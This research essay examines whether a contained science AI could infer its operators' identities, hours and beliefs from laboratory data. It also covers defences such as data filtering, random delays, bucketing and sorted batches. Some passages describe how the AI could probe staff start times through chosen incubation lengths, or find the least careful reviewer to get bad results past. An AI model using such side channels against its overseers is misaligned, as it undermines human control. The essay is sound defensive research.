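Chesler, Wilson and Lariviere (2002) found in *Influences of laboratory environment on behavior* that the differences didn't correlate with the experimenters' age, sex or experience. They thought handling was the likely cause, perhaps because some people stressed the mice more. Stress can dull pain, and the thesis suggests that small differences in how people restrain a mouse might be enough to have this effect. It also lists scent, reaction time, and how easily the mouse comes out of its cage as possible explanations. Reaction time seems the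 weakest of these, since two people with stopwatches would rarely differ by more than a second.

A technician's routine can matter as much as touch. In the same thesis, the first mouse taken from a cage took longer to react than its cage-mates. The difference vanished when the experimenters moved each tested mouse to a separate cage, which suggests that returning mice had somehow alarmed the others. Testing order also changed how well morphine seemed to work. The dose that gave half the maximum pain relief was 14.2 mg/kg for the first mouse and 22.0 mg/kg for the fourth, or 55% more. An AI studying painkillers would therefore have a good scientific reason to find out where the technician puts the mice after testing them.

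Later work gave a larger role to the experimenter's sex. In *Olfactory exposure to males, including men, causes stress and related analgesia*, Sorge, Martin and colleagues (2014) found that male experimenters, but not female ones, made mice and rats less sensitive to pain. According to McGill University's *The scent of a man* (2014), men caused as much stress as 15 minutes of restraint in a tube or a three-minute swim. T-shirts that men had worn the night before had the same effect, so the researchers concluded that the rodents were responding to smell.

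The researchers traced the smell to substances that men's armpits secrete in larger amounts than women's. Mice grimaced less from pain near gauze soaked in these substances, and higher concentrations had a stronger effect. In a test with a stronger irritant, the mice's pain response fell only when they had a visual cue as well as the smell.

Scientific American's *Male researchers stress out rodents* reports that collaborators in Sweden repeated some of the experiments with the same results. The effect also appeared in a test of anxiety. Male guinea pigs, rats, cats and dogs also caused it, but a mouse's own male cage-mates did not.

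This seems to conflict with the earlier finding that experimenters' sex made no difference. Eleven people are too few to rule out such an effect, especially if their handling varied a lot. The time they spent in the room may also have mattered. According to McGill's statement, the response fades, and men should wait with the animals before starting a test.

*Sex-specific stress and biobehavioral responses to human experimenters in rats*, a later study, found no such fading over a longer period. Female and male rats responded differently to male experimenters throughout 14 days of testing, even though the same people had handled them for 10 days beforehand. Tests with worn T-shirts gave mixed results. The evidence that experimenters affect rodents is therefore stronger than the evidence for any simple rule about how the effects of male and female experimenters differ.

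The effect of smell is unusual because a restricted science AI could use it to infer something about its operator from biology alone, without any data about people. The AI might know that male mammals give off certain substances that suppress pain in mice. If its mice were less sensitive to pain on some days, it could suspect that a male mammal had been nearby. It couldn't easily tell a technician from a dog, but the octopus scientists in davidad's thought experiment would presumably not have produced the same pattern, so the data would be evidence against a laboratory run by octopuses.

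### Recognising a hospital from a slide

Howard and colleagues tested much more directly whether a program can tell where data came from. They used The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection with over 20,000 digital slides from many hospitals. For six kinds of cancer, they trained neural networks to identify the hospital that had submitted each slide.

The networks' average AUC for recognising each hospital, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, ranged from 0.964 for one type of lung cancer to 0.998 for one type of kidney cancer. Correcting the colours lowered the scores, but they stayed above 0.85 for every cancer and every method of correction. In breast cancer, the hospital that stood out most before one of these corrections still stood out afterwards.

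Hospitals also treat different patients, so the networks might have recognised the patients rather than the preparation. To check this, Howard and colleagues trained another network on clinical information alone, such as age and tumour stage, and its average AUC was only 0.623. They also artificially changed the staining of 23 of 69 slides from a single hospital. A network picked out the altered slides perfectly, and its AUC never fell below 0.934 after colour correction. Both results suggest that the laboratory's slide preparation identifies a hospital far better than its patients do.

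A network can learn this information without being trained to look for it. *Biased data, biased AI* tested whether two networks of the same design produced internal descriptions of 8,579 slides that revealed which of more than 140 institutions had supplied each slide. Descriptions from a network trained to recognise everyday objects identified the institution with 70% accuracy, and those from a network trained to classify cancers did so with 86% accuracy. The cancer network may have had an advantage because it had trained on slides from the same collection, but its training rewarded it only for naming the cancer.

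A network can learn to use the hospital as a shortcut during training. If one hospital sends mostly advanced tumours, the network can predict a tumour's stage from the shade of pink in that hospital's slides. Howard and colleagues measured how often this happened by keeping each hospital's slides entirely in either the training or the test data. Of 56 medical features their networks had seemed able to predict, 51 became harder to predict, and 20 were no longer detectable.

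### A laboratory that mice did not reveal

The International Brain Laboratory, a large neuroscience collaboration, got the opposite result with mice. *Standardized and reproducible measurement of decision-making in mice* (Aguillon-Rodriguez, Angelaki and colleagues, 2021) describes a task in which a striped pattern appears on one side of a screen and the mouse turns a small steering wheel to bring it to the centre. Seven laboratories in three countries used the same equipment, software, training rules and strain of mouse, and together trained 140 mice to the required standard.

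The researchers then tested whether a classifier could identify a trained mouse's laboratory from three measures: how often the mouse got easy trials right, how faint a pattern it could detect, and how strongly it favoured one side. Across 2,000 random selections of eight mice from each laboratory, the classifier was right 12% of the time on average, compared with 11% when the laboratory names were shuffled. The measures therefore provided almost no information about which laboratory a mouse came from. Two other types of classifier did no better.

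A failure like this could simply mean that the classifier was poor, so the researchers checked it by adding each laboratory's time zone to the data. The classifier then did better than chance, and when it was wrong, it mostly mistook one laboratory for another in the same zone. It could therefore use an obvious clue, though perhaps not a subtle one.

The three measures were also especially unlikely to vary between mice, because a mouse counted as trained, and reached the test, only after it met fixed limits on all of them. The researchers partly addressed this by repeating the analysis with a looser standard, which required only 80% correct on easy trials, and the classifier still failed.

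Other measurements did vary by laboratory. The mice took from 3 to 59 days to learn the task, and both the typical learning time and the time mice took to respond differed significantly between laboratories. One laboratory's mice also completed a different number of trials per session from the rest. The main classifier received none of this information, so an AI that saw the complete training records might succeed where the classifier failed.

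Aguillon-Rodriguez and colleagues suspect that some laboratories simply had more experience with mice and vision research. A commentary on an early version of the work, *How to Control Behavioral Studies for Rodents*, points out that the shared protocol didn't cover how people handled the animals. It suggests standardizing handling, and considering the experimenter's sex and whether the same person always trains each mouse. Handling is one of the few things the laboratories left to individual habit, though nobody has shown that it caused the differences in learning.

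### Site, batch and person

These experiments test different things, so success in one is weak evidence of success in the others. Decoding a site means naming the institution that produced the data, decoding a batch means recognising which samples a laboratory processed together, and decoding a person means recognising one individual's work wherever and whenever it appears.

| What the AI decodes | Evidence | Main uncertainty |
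|---|---|---|
| Site | Direct tests on thousands of tumour slides, nearly always successful, and a failed test on trained mice | Results depend on the type of data |
| Batch | Clusters by date or machine in many biological datasets | The cause of a cluster is often unknown |
| Person | Large differences between experimenters in mouse pain tests | The pain studies measured average differences and did not try to identify anyone |

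The evidence is strongest for identifying sites, which is the information a restricted science AI needs least. If seven laboratories have eight technicians each, identifying one of the 56 people takes about 5.8 bits, and knowing the laboratory provides 2.8 of them. An AI that works with only one laboratory gains nothing from those 2.8 bits, because its results always come from the same place. It still lacks the 3 bits needed to distinguish the eight technicians, and even a detector that identifies hospitals perfectly might not provide any of them.

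Batches are closer to what the AI would need, since one person often prepares a whole batch. But a program could score well by recognising the batch, then fail when the same technician opened a new bottle of reagent. To show that it recognised the person, researchers would have to train it on some days and instruments and test it on others, with every technician using every instrument. Chesler came close to this design by having both experimenters test matched mice on the same day. A stronger test would bring the same two people back in another season and check whether the old differences still identified them.

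### How much standardization helps

Laboratories can get different results even when they use the same equipment and instructions. In *Genetics of mouse behavior* (1999), three laboratories tested the same mouse strains on six behaviours, carefully matching their apparatus, protocols and much of the environment. The mice still behaved differently from one laboratory to another, and on some tests the size of the differences between strains depended on the laboratory.

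The steering-wheel task may have done better because it gives the experimenter and the mouse less room to vary. A computer presents the pattern, records the choice and gives the reward, and the mouse has a demanding task. Aguillon-Rodriguez and colleagues note that earlier failures mostly involved freer behaviour, such as responses to pain or stress. *Automated Home-Cage Testing as a Tool to Improve Reproducibility of Behavioral Research?* discusses testing animals automatically in their home cages, which would further reduce their contact with the experimenter.

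Standardization makes technicians harder to tell apart only if it reduces the differences between them by a larger proportion than it reduces other variation. Suppose the technicians' average yields differ with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and random scatter has a standard deviation of 4. Differences between technicians then account for 2²/(2² + 4²) = 20% of the variance. If better training halves those differences, their share falls to 1²/(1² + 4²), or about 6%. But if new equipment also halves the random scatter, the share returns to 20%, and the AI can tell the technicians apart as well as before.

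Better equipment alone would make technicians easier to tell apart. If a laboratory reduced the scatter in its measurements as much as the GPT-5 protein project did, from over 40% to 17%, while its technicians kept their old habits, an AI would need less than a fifth as many results to detect the same difference between two people.

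## From statistical patterns to knowledge of people

An AI that has sorted its results into eight groups still doesn't know that each group corresponds to a person. To infer that, it would have to combine the traces of working hours, priorities, mistakes and technique, and have some idea of what could have caused them. How much it can infer depends heavily on what it already knows.

### Combining weak traces

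Suppose an AI is trying to tell which of two technicians filled a plate of samples. Their average turnaround times differ by a third of a standard deviation, as in the earlier example. Their average yields differ by half a standard deviation, and the slopes across their plates differ by a whole one. If the three clues are independent, the AI would name the right technician this often:

| Clue | One plate | Five plates known to come from one person |
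|---|---|---|
| Turnaround time | 57% | 65% |
| Average yield | 60% | 71% |
| Slope across the plate | 69% | 87% |
| All three together | 72% | 90% |

Using all three clues is only slightly better than using the best one alone. A trace that links results to each other helps more. For example, a batch number shared by five plates could raise the chance of a correct guess from 72% to 90%.

Several traces can also support the same explanation. By Bayes' rule,

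odds after the evidence = odds before × *L*₁ × *L*₂ × …,

where each *L* is how many times likelier a clue is under one explanation than under its rival. Suppose the AI has twenty independent clues, each twice as likely if people run the laboratory as if machines do. Together they multiply the odds in favour of people by about a million.

But the rule compares only the explanations the AI is considering. Silent weekends favour people over a machine that never stops, but not over a machine with a programmed seven-day timetable. The starting probability of each explanation also matters. In *Side-channels*, davidad has a sealed AI draw its inferences from a "Solomonoff-style prior", which halves an explanation's starting probability for every extra bit of computer code needed to describe it. If describing a person took 10,000 bits more than describing a timetable, the AI would need 10,000 bits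 of evidence favouring the person before it considered the two equally likely. An AI that already knew about mammals and computers could use a shorter description, and one that had read a library of novels would already have the description.

### Eight sources without the idea of a person

A hidden-variable model assumes that each result depends partly on something the AI can't observe. In its simplest form, the probability of a result *y* is

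*p*(*y*) = Σ *w*ₖ *p*ₖ(*y*),

where the sum runs over *K* hidden sources, *w*ₖ is the share of the work that source *k* does, and *p*ₖ describes the results that source tends to produce. The AI fits the model with one source, then two, then three, and keeps the number that best predicts results it hasn't seen. If the eight technicians in the imaginary laboratory differ enough, the answer will be eight. The AI could then learn that source 3 works in the evening, fills plates quickly and rarely flags anything, although nothing in the formula refers to people.

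*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein et al., 2024) found a weak version of this ability in GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model. Each training example used one of two simple functions, such as *x* − 1 or 3*x*, to turn inputs into outputs. The researchers didn't tell the model which function was in use or how many there were. After training, the model identified the functions and their number better than the researchers' baselines, but it still did poorly overall.

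The sources that a model finds may not be people. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) ran 23,602 hip X-rays through a network trained on everyday photographs. The images clustered by the scanner that took them. Similarly, an AI that found eight sources in a laboratory might have found eight pipettes. A source that moves between instruments and disappears for two weeks every summer is more likely to be a person, but an AI with no concept of people would record only that the source moves and is sometimes absent.

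For everything an AI might learn about its operators, the data can support a statistical conclusion, but turning that into a conclusion about people requires a further assumption.

| Fact about the operators | Data the AI needs | Conclusion without any idea of people | Assumption that makes it about people |
|---|---|---|---|
| They exist | Completion times, shifted rows of samples | Something outside works through lists and stops on a timetable | Some outside processes are living agents |
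| How many there are | Many measurements per sample, across several instruments | There are eight sources of variation | One source is one person |
| When they work | A few weeks of completion times | Each source is active at certain hours | An inactive source has gone home |
| Who did what | Results that the AI can link to each other | Each result has a probable source | Habits belong to people and last |
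| What the organization wants | The order in which competing requests start, and refusals | Type A usually goes before type B | People act roughly in line with their goals |
| What the operators believe | Flags and repeats on results the AI chose itself | Source 3 flags yields above 80% | A flag expresses an expectation |

The data for the first four rows come from ordinary work. For the last two, the AI would probably have to design experiments, because ordinary requests rarely let it distinguish a preference from a convenient routine, or an expectation from a rule in the laboratory's manual.

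### Why training rewards a model of the operators

Nobody has to ask an AI to look for these sources, because knowing them makes its predictions more accurate. In the earlier example where differences between technicians made up 20% of the variance in yield, an AI that knew who did each job could cut its average squared error by 20%. For measurements that follow a bell curve, explaining a share *r* of the variance saves

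½ log₂(1/(1 − *r*))

bits per result, or about 0.16 bits here. The imaginary laboratory returns about 10,400 results a year, so the total is nearly 1,700 bits, far more than it takes to store eight averages. The AI gets the full saving only if other traces, such as earlier plates from the same batch, show whose work it is looking at.

*Clever Hans in Chemistry* (Blevins and Quigley, 2025) describes a program trained to guess, from a molecule's structure alone, which author reported it. The study used ChEMBL, a public database of molecules and their effects on proteins, and linked each molecule to the people who published it. With 1,815 prolific authors to choose from, the program's first guess was right 27% of the time, and one of its first five guesses was right 60% of the time. Guessing the most common authors would have succeeded 0.03% and 0.15% of the time. The test molecules had different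 core structures from the training molecules, so the program wasn't just matching near-copies.

Blevins and Quigley then trained a second program to predict whether a molecule would act on a given protein. It received the protein's name and the first program's list of probable authors, but not the molecule's structure. Its AUC was 0.652, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A similar program that received the structure scored 0.656. For this prediction, knowing who probably made a molecule and what they usually work on was therefore almost as useful as knowing its structure.

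There are two reasons for caution. Both programs predicted activity rather poorly, and the list of probable authors indirectly encoded much of the chemistry, since simple classifiers could recover many of a molecule's structural features from it, with a typical AUC of about 0.9. The "authors" are also mostly heads of research groups, so the program recognised a group's habits and favourite targets rather than an individual chemist's work. Still, the result shows that a purely chemical dataset can contain a detailed record of who worked on what.

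The tumour slides that reveal which hospital they came from are another example of the same incentive. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten general-purpose networks for such slides and found that their internal representations identified a slide's medical centre more accurately than its cancer type. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that a later comparison of 20 such networks found none fully robust to differences between centres.

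Badgeley and colleagues came closer to inferring information about operators. They trained networks to predict 14 facts about how the hospital had handled each X-ray, including the technician, the radiologist and the waiting times. All 14 predictions beat chance, with an AUC of 1.00 for the scanner model and 0.79 for whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority. However, the researchers had reduced each fact to two categories, so a network that predicted the technician category well had not learned to name individuals. It may also have based its prediction on the scanner that certain technicians used.

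They also tested whether these facts helped to predict fractures. A network given only the X-ray detected hip fractures with an AUC of 0.78. When the researchers chose healthy comparison patients whose personal details and hospital handling resembled those of the fracture patients, the AUC fell to 0.52, so the network had apparently learned very little about broken bones. But when they ran a similar test on another group's network, matching patients on fewer details, its AUC stayed at 0.99. Training doesn't always favour the shortcut, and a network that detects fractures well enough may not rely on it.

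An AI can do all of this without modeling anyone's beliefs. Suppose a technician flags every yield above 80% because she thinks such yields are impossible. The rule "source 3 flags yields above 80%" predicts her flags perfectly, so also modeling her belief would not improve the predictions. But if she reads about a reaction with a 95% yield and stops flagging high values, an AI that knows only the rule will make mistakes until it learns a new one. An AI that had represented her belief and knew what she had read could have predicted the change.

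A laboratory could reward that kind of model, because the technicians learn from the AI's experiments. After several well-controlled runs with high yields, the staff may come to accept high yields in general, and an AI that tracks what they have seen will better predict which results they will flag. It could do this with a running average of recent yields, without understanding belief, and even that would help an AI that wants to get a bad result past a reviewer.

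### The same records, with and without knowledge of people

Suppose two AIs receive the same year of laboratory records, one built on a language model and the other trained only on technical data. Both detect that work stops for two days in every seven, but only the first recognises this as a weekend. If the records contain dates and the laboratory also closes on the fourth Thursday of November, the second finds only an unexplained exception to the cycle, while the first can guess that the staff are in the United States and draw on what it has read about American workplaces.

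In another experiment, Treutlein and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on the distances between known cities and an unknown "City 50337", leaving out any known city within 2,000 km. No single distance was enough to identify the place. When they later asked for the city's real name, such as Paris, the model answered correctly 56% of the time. It could also answer questions about the local food, although the distances contained no information about food, because it had worked out the location and could use the geography it already knew.

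The model can also average noisy evidence. After training on individual coin flips, GPT-3.5 assigned more probability to the right bias when choosing between a 70% and an 80% chance of heads. Telling these apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 flips. Treutlein and colleagues thought models of that time were unlikely to make the more complex inferences that would matter for safety, but GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task they gave to both. Both models are now very old, so their failures are weak evidence of what current systems can't do.

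Researchers call this "out-of-context reasoning" because the evidence is in the training data, not in the question. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) studies how models use facts from earlier training to explain new observations. A model can even adopt a whole outlook from a narrow clue. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model trained to give 19th-century bird names began to behave in general as if it were living in the 19th century. A language model trained on a laboratory's results might similarly recognise "a busy laboratory near a deadline" and infer other details of the situation.

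An AI without this background can still learn a lot of structure. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, trained a language model on English text from before 1931 and asked similar models to write programs in Python, a language that appeared sixty years later. The models sometimes succeeded when given a few examples. Given a function that encodes a message by shifting its letters, talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. But all the correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples, and models of the same design trained on the modern web did far better.

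The technical AI would probably resemble talkie in this respect. It could predict and reverse patterns in its records but would lack the background that makes them easy to interpret. The comparison overestimates the technical AI, though, because talkie was trained only on text written by people. Kumar and Garrabrant expect an AI trained in a computer-generated virtual environment to be much less likely to model humans than one trained on human text and video.

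### How well developers can withhold knowledge of people

Most useful technical data comes from people, so developers would have to filter it. Chemists write that they stirred a mixture overnight or left it over the weekend, and a few such phrases would reveal the human working week. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that models can learn effectively from short passages inside otherwise harmless documents, so removing only documents mainly about people would not be enough.

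Filtering training data does work to a degree. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a model trained on data filtered to remove hazardous biology scored lower on a test of that subject than an unfiltered model. It still scored lower after training on the test's format, so it probably lacked the knowledge and wasn't just confused by the questions.

Language models trained on historical text show how information can get past a filter. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tried to remove everything written after 1913, including library stamps and web addresses. One version of their model still correctly recalled between 0.1% and 0.6% of later events, depending on how strictly they judged the answers. A more capable model might have revealed a larger leak, since by the strict standard this one could recall only 6.2% of events from before 1913. The researchers traced its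 knowledge of the 1964 Civil Rights Act to an error in the library's metadata. Some catalogue records gave the year a journal began, so later volumes of old journals passed the filter. Levine and colleagues had similar trouble with talkie, which had learned about Roosevelt's presidency and some details of the Second World War.

A stricter filter also removes useful science. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) used two filters to withhold biology from a model trained on Wikipedia. The stronger one also removed articles on chemistry, medicine and the environment because they were likely to contain biology. Developers who want to withhold psychology might also have to withhold neuroscience and primate behaviour, and perhaps the pharmacology of sedatives.

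*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) points out that if developers remove every harmful sample, the trained model has zero mutual information with those samples. But the remaining data may still support the task those samples would have taught. For example, an AI that has never read about human tiredness can still learn from animal studies that mammals make more mistakes when they lack sleep.

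Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested filtering in AIs much more like a restricted science AI. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, not from human text. The researchers trained models of several sizes with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins and hardly changed their performance on others, and larger models lost more. Even so, as the filtered models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, they still improved at predicting the effects of viral mutations, by about 36% as much as the unfiltered models did (margin of error 13% to 60%).

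The filtered models also relearned quickly. Further training on the missing proteins restored the largest model's lost performance with at most about $80 of computing time and at most about 0.4% as much data as the original training. *DETER* (2026) reports that actively suppressing a subject during training makes it harder to relearn than filtering alone does.

Laboratory traces contain far less information about people than a set of viral proteins does about viruses, so an AI would relearn psychology from them more slowly than it could relearn virology from the proteins. But if developers keep training the AI on its own results, it will keep learning about its operators from them, and filtering the original training data cannot prevent this.

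### How much a capable AI could conclude

Traces can suggest human involvement without establishing it, as they did at the Parkes radio telescope in Australia. For years, the telescope occasionally picked up bursts, called perytons, that resembled signals from distant galaxies. Petroff, Keane and colleagues (2015) note in *Identifying the source of perytons at the Parkes radio telescope* that the 25 perytons in earlier publications occurred only during office hours and mostly on weekdays, which suggested human activity to astronomers. *Perytons and their Possible Sources* (2014) still allowed for either an artificial source or a local natural one. According to *Fast Radio Bursts* (2018), scientists had considered atmospheric discharges, meteors and passing aircraft.

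A second channel, radio noise, narrowed the search. In January 2015, three perytons coincided with noise at the frequencies microwave ovens use, and this noise was also most common between nine and five. The astronomers ran the observatory's ovens with mugs of water inside, but the results were inconclusive. Then they opened the staff kitchen oven's door while it was running, and the telescope recorded three perytons at exactly those moments.

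Once Petroff and colleagues knew the cause, they could interpret old records. In June 1998, the telescope had recorded 16 perytons in seven minutes, many of them 22 seconds apart, the interval at which the kitchen oven switches on and off at reduced power. Seventeen years later, they concluded that somebody had set the oven below full power and opened the door several times. They could not reproduce the bursts with the door closed, and could only guess that the person had left some foil inside.

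This is good evidence that a capable AI could infer facts about its operators from weak clues. Timing, frequency and direction together pointed to two particular ovens as the source of the bursts, and one experiment confirmed it. A deployed science AI can also run experiments, and it would have thousands of results instead of a few dozen bursts. Even with gaps in its knowledge, it could infer working hours and group results by source, because those patterns are strong and it can test them by making predictions. It could probably also estimate the number of sources and learn rules for which requests go first and which readings get flagged.

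The same story also gives some reason to doubt that an AI could go further. Human experts who ate lunch in that kitchen took years to connect the signals with it, and they needed to know what an office and a microwave oven were. An AI that knew only radio physics might have found two nearby sources that were active for part of each day, and even the 22-second cycle, without inferring that people were heating their lunch. In a laboratory, programmed machines, courier timetables and ageing reagents can produce many of the same traces as people.

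The doubters' argument is strongest for goals and beliefs, where even a perfect record of behaviour leaves several explanations open. It also applies to the claim that people exist at all, since an AI could treat each technician as an unreliable robot. It is much weaker for the rota or the identity of a particular worker, because an AI can use those without deciding what the workers are. An AI that lacked the idea of a person would find it harder to bargain with the staff or lie to them convincingly, but it would have little extra trouble finding the least careful reviewer.

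### A direct test

Badgeley and colleagues tested image networks, and Blevins and Quigley tested programs given only data on molecules. A direct test of a science AI would use records from a working laboratory where the researchers knew the facts about the staff and had planted some of those facts.

1. Assign jobs to eight technicians at random and have each of them use every instrument, so that neither the request nor the equipment reveals who did the work.
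2. Plant one fact of each kind from the table above. For example, move the shift change by an hour, run one type of request first for a month, and ask one technician to follow a false guideline that yields above 60% indicate contamination.
3. Keep the staff records in a separate file that no model ever sees in training.
4. Add decoys by programming robots to imitate some of the technicians' timetables and measurement habits.
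5. Train pairs of models of the same design and size on the same results, one with a technical background only and one with ordinary human text as well. Levine and colleagues' comparison of talkie with its "modern twin" is a useful template.
6. Test the models on later months, and compare their scores with those on shuffled staff records.

The technical model would have no words for people, so the researchers couldn't test it by asking questions about them. They could instead train a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the planted facts from the model's internal activity. But a probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers should also erase that information from the model's activity and check whether its predictions get worse.

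The decoys would show whether a model distinguishes people from machines. If it treats a technician and her robot imitator alike, it has learned only a pattern of work. The false guideline would test for beliefs. Halfway through, the researchers could show the technician a carefully controlled result from one of the AI's own experiments, with a clean yield of 75%, and tell her to use her own judgement from then on. The AI's data would include the result but no new flags yet. A model that had learned only her habit would predict that she would keep flagging high yields in other reactions. If a model predicted instead that she would stop, it would have represented something close to what she believed. If only the model with human text did this, withholding the text would have protected the staff, at least at that size and with that much data.

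## Hiding timing with fixed schedules, batches and random delays

If developers can keep operators' working hours out of the data an AI receives, they don't need to know what it would infer from those hours. A random delay holds each result for a random length of time. Timing normalization releases results at times that don't depend on when staff finished the work. Batching releases several results together, which hides when each was finished and in what order. Each of these methods is a short algorithm, so developers can work out how much timing information it leaks and how much it delays results.

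### Random delays

Suppose the laboratory's software picks a delay between 0 and 120 minutes for each result, with every length equally likely. In the earlier example, two technicians' average turnaround times differed by 10 minutes and each had a standard deviation of 30. The added delay has a standard deviation of 120/√12, or about 35 minutes. Variances add, so the new total is

√(30² + 35²) ≈ 46 minutes.

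The number of results an observer needs grows with the variance, so an AI that averages its results needs only about 2.3 times as many once random delays are added. Without the delays, naming the right technician 99% of the time took 200 results, or eight weeks of one person's work. With them, it would take about 470 results, or 19 weeks, and each result would arrive an hour later on average.

The delay hides the shifts even less. Results that arrive between 15:00 and 17:00 could now come from either shift, but only an eighth of all results arrive then. The AI still gets about 0.91 bits of information about the shift from each completion time, compared with 1 bit without the delay.

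A random delay with a fixed maximum also fails to hide any wait longer than that maximum, as Kang and Moskowitz (1993) point out in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*. If an unobstructed job takes at most an hour and the random delay adds at most two, something else must have held up a result that takes over three hours. A weekend gap in results also remains almost unchanged.

Kang and Moskowitz prefer exponential delays, which are usually short but have no upper limit. With the same average of 60 minutes, an exponential delay has a standard deviation of 60 minutes. An AI that only averages would need five times as many results as without a delay. A better statistical method would need only about 2.8 times as many, because many exponential delays are close to zero, which leaves the earliest results nearly undisguised. The delay would exceed three hours for about 5% of results.

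Random delays can also work well for one kind of task and badly for another. In *Tail Victims in Termination Timing Channel Defenses beyond Cryptographic Kernels*, Wei, Harris and colleagues tried to identify a program's secret input from its running time, with three guesses. One random-delay scheme cut their success rate from 56.5% to 17% for a program that analyses networks. The same scheme left it at 41.5% for a web browser, where the secret was the website. Running times often fall into separate clusters, and modest random delays don't make those clusters overlap. A laboratory has the same problem, since some results come back the same day and others wait overnight.

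### Fixed release times

Under timing normalization, the software might release everything at 23:00, when the evening shift ends. A result that is ready by then goes out, and one that isn't waits for the next day's release. If 2% of results miss their release, lateness can carry at most

0.02 log₂(1/0.02) + 0.98 log₂(1/0.98) ≈ 0.14 bits

per result. For 40 results, that is under 6 bits a day, compared with up to 420 from timestamps recorded to the minute. Unlike the figures for random delays, this is a limit on what the AI could learn about anything from lateness, however clever its statistics. It assumes that no result is more than one release late.

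The delay depends on the slowest results, since the deadline has to allow for them. In the earlier example of an instrument that is busy 80% of the time, jobs wait four hours on average before they start. But 2% wait more than 18 hours, so a deadline that 98% of jobs can meet has to allow about 18 hours for waiting. If only 0.1% of jobs were late, the limit on leakage would fall to about 0.01 bits per result, but the deadline would have to allow 33 hours.

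A defence that leaks little on average can still reveal some secrets completely. If all the late results came from one technician, for example, each late result would identify that person. Wei and colleagues call the secrets that a defence protects worst its "tail victims" and argue that researchers should report them separately.

### Why a thousand results can leak 1,000 bits or 10

The general version of this defence is bucketing, which sorts finishing times into a few buckets and reveals only which bucket each one falls into. Boris Köpf and Markus Dürmuth proposed it in 2009 to protect encryption keys.

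Suppose the AI receives 1,000 results, each released either on time or late. If it can see which ones were late, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible patterns, so the pattern could carry up to 1,000 bits. If it can see only how many were late, the count has 1,001 possible values, from 0 to 1,000, and carries at most log₂ 1001, or about 10 bits.

The AI has to know which request each result answers, so a laboratory can't hide which results were late. That information is useless, however, if the staff run the requests in random order and each has the same chance of being late, regardless of its content. Chance then determines which requests are late, and the AI can learn about the staff only from how many are late. Cryptographers get the same effect from blinding, which disguises each message with a random number before the computer processes it, so that an attacker can't connect a particular message with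 its timing.

For blinded systems, Köpf and Dürmuth proved that *n* measurements with *k* possible timings leak at most *k* log₂(*n* + 1) bits about a fixed secret. With two slots and 1,000 results, that is about 20 bits. Köpf and Smith (2010), in *Vulnerability bounds and leakage resilience of blinded cryptography under timing attacks*, tightened the bound, which Dantas, Gay and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Bucketing in Systems with Non-Deterministic Timing Behavior*, give as

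log₂ C(*n* + *k* − 1, *n*),

where C counts the ways to divide *n* results among *k* slots when only the number in each slot matters. For two slots this is exactly the 10 bits calculated above. Ten slots would raise it to about 71 bits. A whole year of 10,400 results in two slots could leak only 13.3 bits.

Backes and Köpf showed that blinding alone slows a timing leak, but that the timings eventually reveal everything they can. Dantas and colleagues illustrate the benefit of adding bucketing, using a flawed program with a 512-bit key and up to 512 possible running times. Without bucketing, the upper bound on the leak is high enough that 153 measurements could reveal the whole key. With three buckets, the same number of measurements can reveal at most 14 bits.

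These bounds cover facts that stay the same, such as a technician's usual speed. Facts that change, such as who is ill this week, can provide new information each time they change. The bounds also don't apply if the AI can influence which results are late. Terauchi and Antonopoulos prove this in *A Formal Analysis of Timing Channel Security via Bucketing*, using a two-bucket system. The attacker names a position in the secret, and the system replies in the early bucket if the binary digit there is 0 and in the late one if it is 1. The attacker can therefore learn an *n*-digit secret with only *n* queries, and could write them all in advance.

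An AI could do something similar with incubation times. Suppose the laboratory opens at 7:00, results are released at 23:00, and a reaction needs 15 and a half hours. The result will be ready for the release only if somebody starts the reaction by 7:30. By changing the incubation time from day to day, the AI could find out when the first technician usually starts work. If that person were punctual, it could distinguish 16 possible starting times in as few as four days. A request for a longer incubation would look like ordinary chemistry.

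Terauchi and Antonopoulos also show that bucketing works if the timing doesn't depend on anything the attacker chooses, though it may depend on the secret, and if the system's normal answers are safe. A laboratory could come close to meeting these conditions by assigning every reaction longer than eight hours to a later release before starting it, so that all requests have plenty of time to spare.

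Even when the attacker chooses the queries, bucketing can greatly slow some attacks. In another of their examples, a login program compares a guess with the password one binary digit at a time and stops at the first mistake, so its running time shows how many digits were right. An attacker can find a 64-digit password this way in 64 guesses, but with four buckets would have at most about an even chance of finding it after 32,000.

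Real software also doesn't release results exactly at the bucket boundaries. When Dantas and colleagues built bucketing into Java programs and the Linux operating system, results came out at slightly varying times after each boundary. The attacker therefore saw far more than a few possible timings, which raised the theoretical limit on the leak. The measured capacity of the timing channel still fell by 84% in the Java version and 78% in the Linux one. Developers of a science AI could avoid this variation by pausing the AI until the whole release is ready.

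When a program ran past the last bucket, Dantas and colleagues released its output as soon as it finished, which reveals its exact finishing time. The alternative was to discard the output, which users might not accept.

### Hiding the order and the number of results

A batch can leak information through the order of its results, even if they all arrive at the same moment. *Cross-Router Covert Channels* (2019) distinguishes timing channels from sorting channels, which carry a message in the order of the packets. Forty results have 40! possible orders, so a file that lists them in order of completion could carry up to 159 bits. Sorting the list by request number reduces this to zero without affecting the science, and is probably the easiest defence available to a laboratory.

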